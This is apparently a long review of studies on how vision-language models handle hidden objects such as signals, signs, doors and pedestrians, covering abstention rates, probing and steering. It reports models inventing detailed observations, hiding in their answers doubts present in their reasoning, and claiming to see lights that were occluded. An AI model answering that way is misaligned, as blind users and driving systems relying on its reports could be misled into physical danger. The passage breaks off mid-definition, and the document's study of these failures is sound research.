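The standard prompt did not mention abstention. The guided prompt also told the model to reply "I don't know" when it lacked enough evidence for a definite answer. The table gives results for some of the models on the occlusion pairs. Abstention recall is the share of blocked videos on which the model abstained, and false abstention is the share of clear videos on which it abstained.

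| Model | Abstention recall, standard | Abstention recall, guided | False abstention, standard | False abstention, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 75.7% | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 21.9% | 88.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7% | 82.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.0% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.9% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
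| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7% | 58.4% | 4.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 21.8% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 20.0% |

The larger models' definite answers on blocked videos are hard to explain as a failure of perception. Adding one sentence that invited abstention raised GPT-5's abstention on these videos from 2.0% to 72.8% at medium reasoning, while its false abstentions stayed below 3%. A model that could not tell a blocked view from a clear one would have abstained more on both. Gemma 4 E4B came closer to that pattern, since much of its added abstention was on videos it could have answered. Qwen3-VL-8B did not become more cautious on blocked videos. Even with the added sentence, the better models still gave a definite answer on roughly 10% to 25% of the blocked videos.

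The low rates under the standard prompt partly reflect its wording, which described the model as part of a robot, said its output would inform real-time control, and asked for a final answer. A casual question about a photograph puts less pressure on the model to answer, but a vehicle's planning module may apply the same pressure. Software also often requires answers in a fixed format, so the researchers tested a third prompt that asked for a reason and a final answer in separate fields. They describe this format as a weak cue to abstain, but its effect on the occlusion pairs was mixed. Abstention recall doubled for the large Qwen3-VL models and fell from 18.8% to 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

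Some of the paper's numbers come from an earlier evaluation and can differ greatly from the later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning, one comparison gives an abstention recall of 13.6% on blocked videos, which comes from the original evaluation according to its caption. The main text and the detailed results both give 21.9%, which is the better number to use.

The earlier numbers also exaggerate the gap between detecting faulty questions and noticing missing visual evidence. They show GPT-5 with medium reasoning abstaining on 14.6% of false-premise questions but only about 0.1% of videos that stopped too soon, a 197-fold difference. The detailed results give 6.1% for the shortened videos, which reduces the ratio to about 2.4. For occlusion, the Gemini models show a modest gap between blocked videos and unobservable details, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained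 slightly more often on the blocked videos.

Models also abstained more often when the occluder was more obvious. In the benchmark's original version, they abstained uninvited in 27.0% of cases in the three scenarios with the most explicit occluders, and in 4.9% across the other twelve. The highest rate, 41.4%, was for a scenario in which two balls race through a tunnel. When the question was whether a block would slide off a surface, no model abstained uninvited, and inviting them to abstain raised the rate only to 3.8%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that prompting has little effect on such questions because models have strong expectations about physics. A van is an obvious occluder, which should make abstaining more likely, but stopped cars and waiting people also create a strong expectation about the signal.

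### Reading the model's activations

Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to test whether the activations differ between unanswerable and answerable questions even when the prompt doesn't warn that a question may be unanswerable. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable item a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

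A probe trained and tested on videos from the same group scored 1.0 from the first layer onwards. This proves very little, because only one of the two videos has a wall in it and the probe may be detecting the wall. The researchers therefore trained each probe on one group and tested it on another. The best-known result, an AUROC of 0.91, came from a probe trained on blocked and clear videos and tested on false-premise questions. For a hidden signal, the opposite direction is more informative, because it tests whether a probe trained without any blocked videos can pick one out.

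| Group used to train the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic motion | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Unobservable detail | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False premise | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

All nine AUROC values are above chance, though the signal is clearly weaker in Gemma. The probes could not have relied on what a wall looks like. In the two lower rows, they could not have learned any visual difference, because both items in each training pair used the same video and only the question changed.

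The researchers then kept only the unanswerable items to which the model had given a definite answer, along with their answerable partners. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores on occlusion remained between 0.83 and 0.88. The activations separated blocked views from clear ones even when the model answered as if it could see.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer to report for each combination. The signal also depended on the scene. A simpler classifier detected 89% of cases in which the outcome lay behind a wall, but only 34% of those in which an object was due to come out of a tunnel.

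A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract a distinction from the activations, but not that the model uses this distinction when it generates its answer. The distinction also may not be about missing evidence, since the probe might be detecting some other property that unanswerable items share, such as being unusual.

### Changing the activations

A steering experiment tests whether a direction in the model's activations can affect its answers. Pramono and colleagues averaged the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B at layer 20 for unanswerable items, did the same for answerable ones, and took the difference. After scaling this difference to length 1, they had a direction *v*. While the model answered questions from another group, they changed its activations *h* at every step:

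h → h + αv

A positive α pushes the activations towards those typical of unanswerable items, and a negative α pushes them away.

In one test, the researchers took the direction they had extracted from questions about unobservable details, without using any blocked videos, and applied it to the occlusion videos under the guided prompt. Without steering, the model never abstained on the 50 clear videos. With α at 2, 5 and 10, it abstained on 4%, 12% and 48% of them. Steering the other way on the blocked videos reduced abstention from 46% to 14%.

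Averaged over eight combinations of groups, steering towards abstention at full strength raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54% under the guided prompt, which offered "I don't know" as a reply, but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. Pramono and colleagues infer that the standard prompt stops an existing signal from reaching the output. A simpler possibility is that the guided prompt supplies a reply that steering can make more likely. The pattern does not hold for every model. Under the standard prompt, steering raised abstention moderately on Gemma 4 E4B, from 3% to 17%, and on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B it worked as well as under the guided prompt.

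Steering provides stronger evidence than probing because it changes the answer while the video, question and prompt stay the same. But it only shows that amplifying the direction can change the answer, and the model may not rely on that direction in normal use. The researchers acknowledge this. They also note that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge, and that a large α may push the activations into states that never occur naturally. The percentages are not estimates of ordinary behaviour, since even before steering the model abstained on 46% of the blocked videos in this experiment, compared with 10.9% in the main benchmark under the same prompt.

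Steering does not repair the failure either. To demonstrate control, the experiment made the model abstain on clear videos, where abstaining is a mistake. A useful intervention would have to make the model abstain only when the view was blocked.

### Invented observations and reasoning

Most confabulations on these videos are invented observations, which can be very detailed. In one blocked video, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that an object entered from the right at one second, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounded. Pramono and colleagues used another language model to classify the answers behind their rate of 87% to 99%, but two of the researchers checked 100 cases without seeing its labels, and their own labels closely matched them for this category.

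At most 9% of the final answers contained both an outcome and a statement that it was impossible to determine, although the automated classifier missed many such cases. Doubt was more common in the reasoning that some models write before answering. In 17% to 24% of confabulations from three reasoning models, the reasoning contained doubts that the answer left out. These cases are explicit cognitive failures, but they are a minority. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's internal activity, so a lack of stated doubt does not imply a perceptual failure.

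Reasoning step by step before answering made some models abstain more often and others less often. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44.1% of the blocked videos with reasoning and 14.4% without it. For the largest version of Qwen3-VL, the reasoning variant abstained on 9.9% and the ordinary variant on 13.5%. The gap was wider for videos that stopped early, where the reasoning variant abstained on 1.8% and the ordinary variant on 11.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller reasoning budget made little difference to abstention but raised the share of confabulations with invented observations from 87% to 96%.

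Pramono and colleagues suspect that training explains this, and that some models learned to reason under rewards that favoured fluent, committed answers. Their data cannot test this because the Gemini and Qwen models differ in many other ways. The harm also depended on the prompt. When invited to say "I don't know", the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 74% of unanswerable items across the four groups, compared with 66% for the ordinary version.

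Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with and without reasoning on both O-Bench and TRAPSBench. Reasoning barely changed its accuracy at judging whether an object was partly covered in O-Bench (76.6% to 76.9%), but tripled its abstention on the blocked TRAPSBench videos. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast suggests that reasoning helped this model act on an occlusion more than detect one. Reasoning improved Claude 4 Opus's detection accuracy more, from 43.5% to 51.4%, but only to chance level. All six models in the study by Maheshwari and colleagues reasoned before answering and still did badly on the occlusion questions.

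### Both failures in one street scene

Perceptual and cognitive failures can both occur, because the studies used tasks that require different kinds of information. A model needs only a coarse signal that evidence is missing in order to abstain, but it needs detailed information about edges and depth to name a hidden object or estimate how much of it is covered. A model could lose much of that detail and still keep the coarse signal.

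Qwen3-VL-8B offers some support for this view, because two of the studies examined versions of it. The probes that transferred to blocked videos worked best at layer 2 or layer 9, depending on the training group. Both layers are in the language model and therefore come after the mergers.

Even if compression removes spatial detail, some sign that evidence is missing remains. The comparison between the two studies is inexact because the merger study used the reasoning version of the model and TRAPSBench used the ordinary one.

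The balance between cognitive and perceptual failures probably also varies between models. GPT-5's response to the invitation suggests a cognitive failure on blocked videos. Gemma's weaker probe scores and many false abstentions make a perceptual failure more plausible for that model. The probes found a fairly strong signal in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the invitation did not bring it out on the same kind of video, so a prompt may not elicit a signal even when the model has one.

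A street photograph is harder than the TRAPSBench videos. The simulated scenes contain few objects, and a video can show a ball rolling behind a wall, which is strong evidence that something is there. In the photograph, the only trace of the signal may be a few pixels of pole above a van, among dozens of other objects. A model could miss the pole and have no reason to register a hidden signal other than the question's mention of one. It could also encode the obstruction and still infer the signal's state from the stopped cars. None of the four studies probed a model on a street scene with a hidden signal, door or pedestrian, so the share of errors due to each failure is unknown.

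The evidence from inside models also comes only from small, open ones, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, because researchers cannot read the activations of commercial systems and can study only their behaviour. The newest commercial models in these studies were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. Later models may notice more occlusions, or abstain more readily without being told they can, and either change would alter which failure matters most.

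## Hidden signals, signs and doors

The table sorts common cues in photographs for five kinds of hidden object by whether the cue depends on the object's state or only tends to accompany it. The last column gives the more dangerous mistake, which for a fire door depends on who is asking.

| Hidden object | Evidence of its state | Only suggestive | Dangerous wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian signal | A second signal for the same crossing | Stopped cars, people waiting or stepping out | "Walk" when it shows "don't walk" |
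| Vehicle signal | Another signal for the same lane; a green light for traffic that crosses its path | Cars stopped or moving nearby | "Green" when it is red |
| Road sign | An outline that only one sign has; a repeat of the sign further on | The type of road | A speed limit above the real one; a missed "no entry" |
| Bus, train or lift door | The door's edge against its frame; someone passing through | A stopped vehicle, a queue | "Open" when it is closed or closing |
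| Fire door | The gap between door and frame; a wedge on the floor | A "keep shut" notice | "Unlocked" to someone escaping; "closed" to an inspector when it stands open |

### What a junction shows about a hidden signal

Engineers design signal controllers so that crossing streams of traffic do not have green at the same time, except for turning vehicles that must give way. If a photograph shows a green light for the side road, a hidden signal facing the main road must be red, provided the equipment works. A red light for the side road is much weaker evidence that the hidden signal is green.

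A hypothetical junction repeats a 90-second cycle. The main road has green or amber for 40 seconds and the side road for 30. Pedestrians cross for 14 seconds while all traffic waits, and everything is at red for two 3-second gaps. The side road's light is therefore red for 60 seconds, and the main road has green or amber for 40 of those. If the side road's light is red, there is only a 67% chance that the main road has green or amber, whereas a green light on the side road rules out both.

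In the same cycle, stopped cars are weak evidence that the pedestrian signal shows "walk". Traffic on the main road waits at red for 50 seconds, and "walk" is lit for 14 of them, or 28%. A model that answered "walk" because the cars had stopped would be wrong 72% of the time. At junctions where people cross alongside parallel traffic, "walk" may be lit for a larger share of the wait, but turning cars can then cross the pedestrians' path.

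Even the sound inference needs facts that a photograph may not show. The visible green lamp may be an arrow for turning traffic, which doesn't show whether traffic going straight has a green light. A hidden signal may also be dark or flashing because of a fault, and so not following its normal cycle. People stepping into the road are even weaker evidence, since many pedestrians cross on red when they see a gap in traffic.

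A model can also apply a visible light to the wrong stream of traffic. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) includes VLM outputs for street scenes with a black region over part of the view. In one, the model described a red light facing the camera's vehicle while pedestrians and cyclists used a marked crossing. It advised against proceeding because the pedestrians and cyclists were "crossing at a red light". But the red light was for the vehicle, and people crossing in front of waiting traffic may well have a green light of their own.

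In another scene, the black region covered the centre of the view, and the decision was "UNCERTAIN", with the occlusion given as the reason. A VLM can therefore detect that a street scene lacks the evidence it needs. But this decision concerned the whole scene rather than one lamp, and single outputs cannot show how often models respond this way.

### A traffic light behind a car

The closest example to a direct test of a hidden signal is in *V3LMA* (2025), a study of a driving system that gives a language model a written scene description along with visual input. In the frame, a car hides a traffic light that comes into view a little later. When asked whether there was a light and what colour it showed, the model answered that a traffic light was "visible in the image" and green, and that vehicles could proceed.

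The written description in this example contained five entries for green traffic lights, so the model may have taken the colour from the text rather than relied on a scene prior. It could then be right about the colour but misreport its source, because the light was not visible in that frame. A planning module that received both the description and the answer would appear to have two independent reports of a green light when it had only one.

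### Error rates for lights in view

A very simple program can read a traffic light's colour when the lamps are in view. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of unusual driving scenes, takes the pixels inside each light's outline, keeps the bright ones and compares their hues with fixed ranges for red, yellow and green. The result matched human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 lights, and most of the errors involved yellow. The rule accepts a colour only if at least 10 pixels fit the range; otherwise it returns no colour. It ignores nearby cars and people, but it needs the outline of the light first, and finding that is the harder part of the problem in a crowded street.

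Driving models that use VLMs can do much worse. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write a short piece of reasoning and then produce a path for the vehicle. Each model ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, at three kinds of junction, in clear weather with no other traffic and the light fixed at red or green. The table shows how often the reasoning gave the right colour when it mentioned the light.

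| Model | Light | Over 20 m away | 10–20 m | Under 10 m | Past the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Red | 100% | 80.7% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| ORION | Green | 76.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| Alpamayo R1 | Red | 99.6% | 97.8% | 72.1% | 100% |
| Alpamayo R1 | Green | 86.1% | 40.9% | 93.8% | 38.1% |
| Alpamayo v1.5 | Red | 82.6% | 84.1% | 87.3% | not reported |
| Alpamayo v1.5 | Green | 92.5% | 92.3% | 95.6% | 80.3% |

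These results are a baseline rather than a test of occlusion, because nothing blocked the lights on the approach. Almost half of ORION's mentions of a nearby red light described it as green, so if it misreported a partly hidden signal, the occluder might not be the cause. The roads were empty, so stopped cars or waiting people could not have caused the errors. The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage because they were trained on data from real roads, while ORION was trained on data from CARLA.

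The last column may be more relevant to hidden signals. Once the vehicle had passed the light, ORION almost always reported green in its reasoning and Alpamayo R1 mostly reported red, whatever the true colour. If the light had left the camera's view by then, these answers would be defaults, and defaulting to green is more dangerous. But Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, and they had set every other light in the simulated town to green, so ORION may have been describing the light at the next junction.

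A wrong colour in the reasoning is harmful only if it affects the driving. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with text of their own. When they told Alpamayo v1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate, the vehicle hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The false text therefore had most influence where the visual evidence against it was weak, and a hidden signal provides no visual evidence. Text about a red light ahead, however, made ORION drive faster, at 8.18 metres per second on average compared with 6.45.

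The experiment did not give Alpamayo v1.5 a false signal colour, so any claim about how the model would respond to one is an extrapolation. Nguyen and colleagues also expect the effects to be smaller on real roads, where the model's vision should work better.

Models can also mistake the colour of an object's surroundings for the colour of the object. In an example from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), a model correctly said that a green digit on a green background was green. When the researchers recoloured the digit blue, the model still answered "green", and when they recoloured the background, its answer changed to match. In most of the colour errors in that set of images, the model gave the colour of the surroundings. A green van or tree beside a barely visible lamp could similarly lead a model to report a green signal, although the study did not test signals.

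### Road signs at seven levels of visibility

An ordinary road sign has a fixed meaning, so it has no changing state like a signal or door. But an occluder can hide it in the same way, and the surroundings can suggest a likely answer. Some partly hidden signs can still be identified by their outline. In the UK, for example, only the stop sign has eight sides. A speed-limit sign shares its shape with other signs, and only the number tells drivers the limit. A wide road may suggest a high limit, and guessing too high is more dangerous than guessing too low. But a map or an earlier video frame can supply the hidden number, whereas an earlier view of a signal soon goes out of date.

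Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could explain 30 UK traffic signs when parts of them were hidden. They showed each sign in full and with an opaque rectangle that left 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% or 10% of it visible. The rectangle was either placed at random or covered the sign from the bottom edge up. The researchers used the model in four ways, three with a single prompt and one that split the job between several specialised agents, and ran each version three times, producing 4,680 answers.

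Two automated judges, both also GPT-4o, compared each answer with a description that two of the researchers had written. One gave a score out of 10. The other decided only whether the answer had the same meaning as the description. The counts in the paper show how quickly good answers became rare:

| Share of the sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Share of those that the strict judge rejected |
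|---|---|---|
| 100% | 217 of 360 (60%) | 21.7% |
| 80% | 319 of 720 (44%) | 32.0% |
| 70% | 283 of 720 (39%) | 27.6% |
| 50% | 205 of 720 (28%) | 27.3% |
| 30% | 54 of 720 (8%) | 63.0% |
| 20% | 66 of 720 (9%) | 54.5% |
| 10% | 37 of 720 (5%) | 54.1% |

Performance was far from perfect even on uncovered signs, partly because the multi-agent version did badly throughout. Scores dropped most sharply between 50% and 30% visibility. They fell more gradually when the rectangle covering the sign rose from the bottom, because the text and symbols that distinguish one sign from another tend to be in the upper part. A randomly placed rectangle could cover them much earlier.

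The last column suggests that a high-scoring answer is least reliable when most of the sign is hidden. At 30% visibility or less, the strict judge rejected more than half of the answers that had scored above 7. Some of those answers were probably acceptable. When the first author checked 49 answers by hand, the strict judge had rejected 17 that the author considered a match and accepted none that the author considered wrong. The rates for heavily covered signs are also based on only 37 to 66 high-scoring answers at each level.

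Noe and colleagues do not report whether the model tended to guess a common sign or admit doubt, and either could explain a low score. The design also discouraged doubt, because every answer had to end by naming one of 25 categories, and nearly all did. The guide for the hand-checked sample gave 0 for a refusal but 3 or 4 for a wrong answer that was reasonable given what was visible. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of incentive for guessing. Noe and colleagues have released all the answers, so someone could count the guesses and admissions of doubt without repeating the experiment.

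The results may not carry over to newer models, and using GPT-4o to judge its own answers could have biased the scores. The experiment also varied only the rectangle, so it does not show whether the type of road affects a model's answers about a hidden speed limit.

### Open, closed and locked doors

There appears to be no published test in which part of a bus, train, lift or fire door is hidden and a VLM must say whether the door is open, closed or locked. A door's state can be hard to tell even when the whole door is visible. From the front, a sliding door open a few centimetres looks much like a closed one. A bolt usually sits inside the door and its frame, so even a clear photograph may not show whether the door is locked.

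Tests on visible objects suggest that models have trouble distinguishing states such as open and closed, or on and off. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai and Kurita, 2025) used pairs of images that differed in an object's state. For each pair, a model had to identify the state, match a description to the right image and recognise the change between the two. The scoring required consistency across all three tasks, and most of the open models did no better than chance. This test is harder than a single question about a door, so the result does not mean that models only guess when asked one.

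*DoorBot* (2025) gives some idea of how much a door's appearance leaves out. It describes a robot that opens unfamiliar doors using haptic feedback, the forces it senses as it moves. The study then replaced that feedback with predictions from two models that could only see the door. Gemini 1.5 Pro did fairly well on opening (88.89%) and on two kinds of unlocking (93.75% and 86.36%), but it was right only 65% of the time about whether to push or pull. CLIP scored 15% on that question. The haptic method scored 100% on all of these. Both models are old, but a better one still couldn't see a bolt inside a frame.

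#### Finding a hidden handle

In *SceneFunRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill, locating a part that the image does not show. They used 3D scans of indoor scenes to find views in which a functional part, such as a handle or a socket, was within the frame but completely hidden. Reviewers kept 855 cases in which the visible room and the instruction were enough to infer the part's location. An answer counted as correct if its box contained the part and covered less than a quarter of the image. People succeeded in 66.43% of cases, and the best of 16 models, Gemini 3 Flash, in 15.20%.

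Given the instruction "Close the door", three models marked an area near the door frame but did not work out the height and position of the hidden handle. In other examples, models chose a visible object that resembled the target, such as a light switch instead of a socket. A model asked about a hidden door might likewise describe a visible one, although the study did not test this.

When the researchers told the models to ignore visible objects and reason only about hidden regions, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose to 25.03%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have an ability it does not normally use. A simpler explanation is that it drew larger boxes. The corners of its boxes were further from the target's corners on average than before, and picking a random quarter of each picture would succeed almost 25% of the time. Adding general knowledge, such as the fact that sockets are often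 behind furniture, lowered the score to 5.26%.

The benchmark tests location, which, as with the signal pole, is easier to infer than state. A model that scored 100% could still have no basis for saying whether a door is locked.

#### Rooms that a model has not entered

A closed door also hides the room behind it. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 11 VLMs explore 16 simulated offices, homes, clinics and schools during an evacuation alarm and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The eight open models left at least one room unvisited in 95% of their runs. The three commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, explored more.

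The researchers repeated the final question with two room names swapped, keeping the recorded objects, doorways and image the same, to separate the influence of a room's name from that of its contents. The open models switched to the room that now had the name of their original choice in 33% of runs, and the commercial models did so in 22%. When the researchers repeated the original question unchanged, the corresponding figures were 9% and 5%. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the 11 models, and Gemini 4 Argon showed no sign of it. So most of the models sometimes relied more on what a room's name suggested than on what they had recorded about the room.

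In that error, an expectation overrides available evidence, as it did with the altered images of Vo and colleagues. The result doesn't show what a model would report about a room it had never entered, but a name would presumably have more influence with nothing to contradict it. The models did use their observations. With all the names removed, the open models kept their original choice in 65% of runs and the commercial ones in 73%, compared with 75% and 77% when the question was repeated unchanged. The paper gives these results for all the buildings together, with no separate figures for offices.

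The explanations were less reliable than the choices. Between 23% and 40% of the checkable claims in them did not match what the model had observed or the building's layout. The true rate may be a little lower, because the automatic checker rejected some true claims in a sample of 200 but accepted no false ones. Gemini 4 Argon explored the most and made the best maps, but its explanations were the least accurate. A confident reason for choosing a room is therefore poor evidence that the model has seen what it describes.

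La Malfa and colleagues connected the rooms with doorways and did not ask about locked or jammed doors. They acknowledge that exits can become blocked in a real emergency. Someone trying to get out through a fire door most needs to know whether it is blocked.

### Answers for blind users

Models also have to infer from cues whether a seat is free. Blind people already use VLMs to ask about seats, labels and obstacles. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could tell if a seat was free. The prompt said that a seat was taken if someone had left belongings on it or on the table in front of it. They used images of one free chair and four taken ones, and asked about each image 100 times.

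GPT-4o was right 80% of the time overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 63%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every time that the seat was free, so it scored 100% on the free chair and 0% on all four taken ones. Its answers may have been based on the fact that empty-looking chairs are usually available, rather than on the coat or laptop in the image. When shown the free chair, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly answered that it was taken 28% of the time. Five images are too few to estimate how often users would see either error, and all six models are now old.

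The researchers also asked five of the models to guide a user to a free chair. In one of these tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported that the free chair was occupied, and GPT-4o warned of a "wet floor" sign that was not in the image. The researchers had instructed the models in the prompt not to give information that the image did not support. Nothing was hidden in this scene, so GPT-4o's warning is a case of inventing an object rather than an occlusion error.

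*From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, names crossing signals among the cases in which an invented answer can cause physical harm. A false warning about a wet floor, by contrast, may only lead the user to take a detour. The survey describes proposals for assistants to report only what they can verify, to say when an image is too dark, blurred or ambiguous, and to pass difficult questions to a person. A photograph of a van in front of a signal may be bright and sharp, so an assistant would also need to check whether anything hides the object the user asked about.

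Current models cannot be relied on to give such warnings. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University. They surveyed 106 people, excluded responses from those without a visual impairment, and used the rest to design tests for 13 freely available models. Some of the test images and videos deliberately lacked the information needed for an answer. According to Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, the models answered the hardest questions most confidently, even when the material was insufficient. Hildebrandt gives no figures for how often the models abstained, and the study did not include real-time navigation.

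Users can check some answers themselves. They can feel whether a coat is on a chair, push a door to see whether it opens, or take a second photograph from a step to the side, which may bring a hidden sign into view. At pedestrian crossings in the UK, many push-button units have a small cone underneath that turns while the green figure is lit, and some crossings also beep. The cone and the beeps depend directly on the signal's state, so they are better evidence than any description of stopped cars.

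## Parked vehicles, crowds and hidden pedestrians

When a van hides a signal's lamps, the top of the pole can still be visible, so a user can ask what the signal displays. A pedestrian wholly behind the van can't be seen at all, so a user who doesn't know the person is there tends to ask a general question, such as whether the road ahead is clear. A model that answers "yes" has treated the space behind the van as empty.

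That expectation is right most of the time, because few gaps between parked cars have anyone in them. Suppose, for illustration, that one gap in a thousand hides a person about to step out. A model that always answers "clear" would be right 99.9% of the time, and its failures would barely lower its score on a test that measures only accuracy, although they are the cases that matter. The image supports a narrower answer: "Nobody is visible in the road, but the van hides the kerb beyond it."

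A model that sees a head above a car's bonnet can tell that someone is there, but it may have to guess whether that person is waiting or stepping out. Much of the evidence is in the person's legs, feet and movement. The bonnet hides the legs and feet, and a single photograph doesn't show movement.

### How late a child comes into view

Suppose that a car drives along a street with its camera 1.5 m to the side of a parked van. A child stands 0.5 m beyond the van's front corner and 0.5 m in from the line of its side. The camera can see the child once the straight line between them clears the corner. Let *a* be the camera's distance from the van's side, *b* how far in the child stands, and *c* how far the child is beyond the corner. By similar triangles, the child first comes into view at a distance

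d = c × (a + b) / b

ahead of the camera. With these numbers, d is 0.5 × 2 / 0.5, or 2 m.

At 30 km/h, the car covers 8.3 m every second. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 7 m/s², it needs

8.3 × 1 + 8.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13 m

to stop. The braking figure is generous. Pu, Xie and Liu (2026), in *VLM-VPI*, a study of automated driving near pedestrians, describe 0.7 g, which is almost the same, as close to the limit on a dry road. The car covers the 2 m in about a quarter of a second, before the brakes have come on. To be able to stop within 2 m, it would have to pass the van at about 6 km/h.

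Small changes in where the child stands make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Child first visible |
|---|---|
| None | 2 m ahead |
| The car passes 3 m from the van | 3.5 m ahead |
| The child stands 2 m beyond the corner | 8 m ahead |
| The child stands 10 cm in from the line of the van's side | 8 m ahead |
| The child stands 6 cm in | 13 m ahead |

The child in the example has also not yet entered the car's path. A child who runs out comes into view earlier, because *b* shrinks with every step, but seldom early enough. If the child ran at 2 m/s and reached the middle of the car's path as the camera got there, the camera would first see the child about 7 m ahead, 0.8 seconds before reaching them. A camera behind the windscreen sits a metre or two behind the front bumper, so the gap between the bumper and the child is shorter than all these distances.

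At this speed, an accurate report of the child would therefore come too late to prevent a collision. To be useful, the model would need to report earlier that the van hides a place from which someone could step out. How a vehicle should plan for space that may be occupied is a separate problem, but it can't plan for that possibility if the model describes the space as clear.

### Reports about unseen space

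*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* measured how covering part of a street scene changes what models report about it. The study placed a rectangle at a random position over about 8%, 15% or 25% of each image, using images from Cityscapes, a public collection of urban driving scenes. It tested two similar encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, and an older VLM, Qwen2-VL.

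| Measure | Model | Uncovered | 8% covered | 15% covered | 25% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | CLIP | 94% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Omission | SigLIP | 92% | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| Omission | Qwen2-VL | 72% | 74% | 84% | 78% |
| Invention | CLIP | 17% | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| Invention | SigLIP | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Invention | Qwen2-VL | 12% | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| Safety error | CLIP | 58% | 46% | 42% | 32% |
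| Safety error | SigLIP | 80% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| Safety error | Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Omission is the share of images in which the model left out at least one type of safety-critical object in the scene, such as pedestrians or traffic signs. Invention is the average share of the object types the model named that were not in the scene. A safety error is a wrong or unclear answer to the question of whether it is safe to proceed.

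The paper's abstract describes severe failures in all three respects, but the results for occlusion are weaker. Omission was already very high with nothing covered and rose only for Qwen2-VL, while invention fell for all three models. CLIP and SigLIP don't write descriptions, so the study had them rank a list of object types and kept the top few. A pedestrian could therefore be missing because so few types were kept, which is different from a model reporting an empty street.

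The results are even harder to apply to hidden pedestrians because the scoring compares each answer with the original, uncovered scene. If the rectangle covers the only traffic sign and the model doesn't mention one, that counts as an omission, even though the sign wasn't visible. A model that claims to see a pedestrian when the rectangle covers the only one gets credit for a confabulation. The fall in invention therefore doesn't prove that the models became more careful about the covered region.

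Qwen2-VL's safety errors are explained by the study counting every unclear answer as wrong. The model gave a clear yes or no for only 4% of the uncovered images, rising to 22% when a quarter of the image was covered. The study points out that a vehicle needs an answer it can act on, but "I can't tell" may be the best available description of a street with a quarter of the view missing.

Random rectangles are also a poor imitation of parked vehicles. They may cover only sky, whereas parked vehicles line the kerb, where people step out. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses more realistic obstructions. It reconstructs 140 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and adds vehicles that hide an adult or a child who then emerges. Among other things, it measures whether the car slows as it approaches the hidden area, before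 the pedestrian becomes visible. Since the pedestrian is still out of sight, the car must be slowing in response to the hidden space. But this measure covers only driving, and a car might slow down while its model still describes the road as clear. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with false reasoning text showed that a model's words and its driving can be only loosely connected.

Some VLMs have identified hidden space as a danger. In *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026), a VLM looks for blind spots that could affect the drive, and the car asks the vehicle causing the blind spot what is there. In one case study, a car inferred that another vehicle was hiding something important, and that vehicle confirmed it. The hidden object was a pedestrian. In another, the model picked out a construction truck and the vehicle ahead, but dismissed the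 other roadside vehicles as no significant risk for the moment. The paper counts this as correct, and it may have been. But a model that routinely dismissed roadside vehicles would dismiss the van in the worked example, and a few case studies can't show how often models make this mistake.

### Hidden road users that would change the plan

A driver on a busy street needs to anticipate a truck about to pull out from behind a trailer, but can ignore a car parked behind another car. In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs could identify the hidden road users that matter to the driver. They counted a road user as hidden if less than 40% of it was visible, so many of the road users in their cases are partly visible.

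To decide which ones mattered, they used a planner, a program that predicts where the car will go given the road users around it. Let V be the road users that the car can see. The planning divergence is

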